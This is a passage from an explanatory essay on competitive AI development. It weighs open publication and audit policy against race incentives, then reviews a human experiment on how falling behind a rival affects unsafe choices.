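Open source works much better in theory. If every laboratory publishes its findings immediately, nobody can get ahead, so the contest disappears. Each laboratory's research also moves all three forward, so it can no longer get the full benefit of its speed while counting only a third of the risk. The laboratories then slow voluntarily to the pace of the common rule. Publication removes the reward for being slightly faster, as the auctions proposed for stock trading would.

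Real open-weight releases don't work this way. Companies publish a finished model, often months after the research, and keep many of their methods secret. Any delay gives the publisher a head start. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the published findings without sharing their own.

The White House Accord would not slow the modelled race, because it leaves each laboratory free to choose its speed. Its audits might still reduce the danger by making companies do more safety research. If every laboratory had to raise its safety research from 5 to 25 percent of compute, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. But the laboratories would also raise their capability research from 50 to 75 percent of compute, using chips that would otherwise serve customers. They would do this because safer development lets them go faster at the same risk, and the extra speed would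 offset part of the safety benefit.

### Falling behind in an experiment

All these models assume that companies calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested how people actually behave. The researchers recruited 471 people online and analysed data from 338 of them, who played in 172 pairs.

Each player ran a company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Players also earned a few points in each round.

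| Your choice | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 point | 0.6 points |
| Unsafe | 2.4 points | 2 points |

The winner could then lose everything in a setback. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Players were no more careful with a maximum risk of 90 percent than with 60 percent, choosing unsafe development in about 56 percent of rounds in both groups. Players' general willingness to take risks, measured with a choice of gambles, didn't predict their choices either. In a group added later, with a maximum risk of 10 percent, players chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time.

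The payoffs help explain why the maximum mattered so little. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays safe, a single unsafe choice is enough to win the whole prize. That choice carries a setback risk of 7 percent if the maximum is 60 percent, and 10 percent if it is 90. The expected result is about 103 points in the first case and 99 in the second, compared with 59 for playing safe throughout and splitting the prize.

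The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's last move. If the rival had just played unsafe, a player's odds of doing the same were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the other factors included in the analysis. In the preregistered type of analysis, which allows for differences between pairs, the odds were only 1.3 times as high and the result was borderline (p = 0.057). Some pairs may simply have played more aggressively throughout.

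The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker still. When both players had just played safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by 26 percent in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and by 21 percent in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, the same estimates suggest that those who were ahead took more risks. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed.

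The experiment supports the view that people tend to match an aggressive rival, as firms do between the two cutoffs in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. It provides little evidence on whether companies would restrain themselves to avoid a shared disaster, because each player's unsafe choices endangered only that player. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition. Company boards with months to decide and billions at stake may also act differently from people playing for £2.
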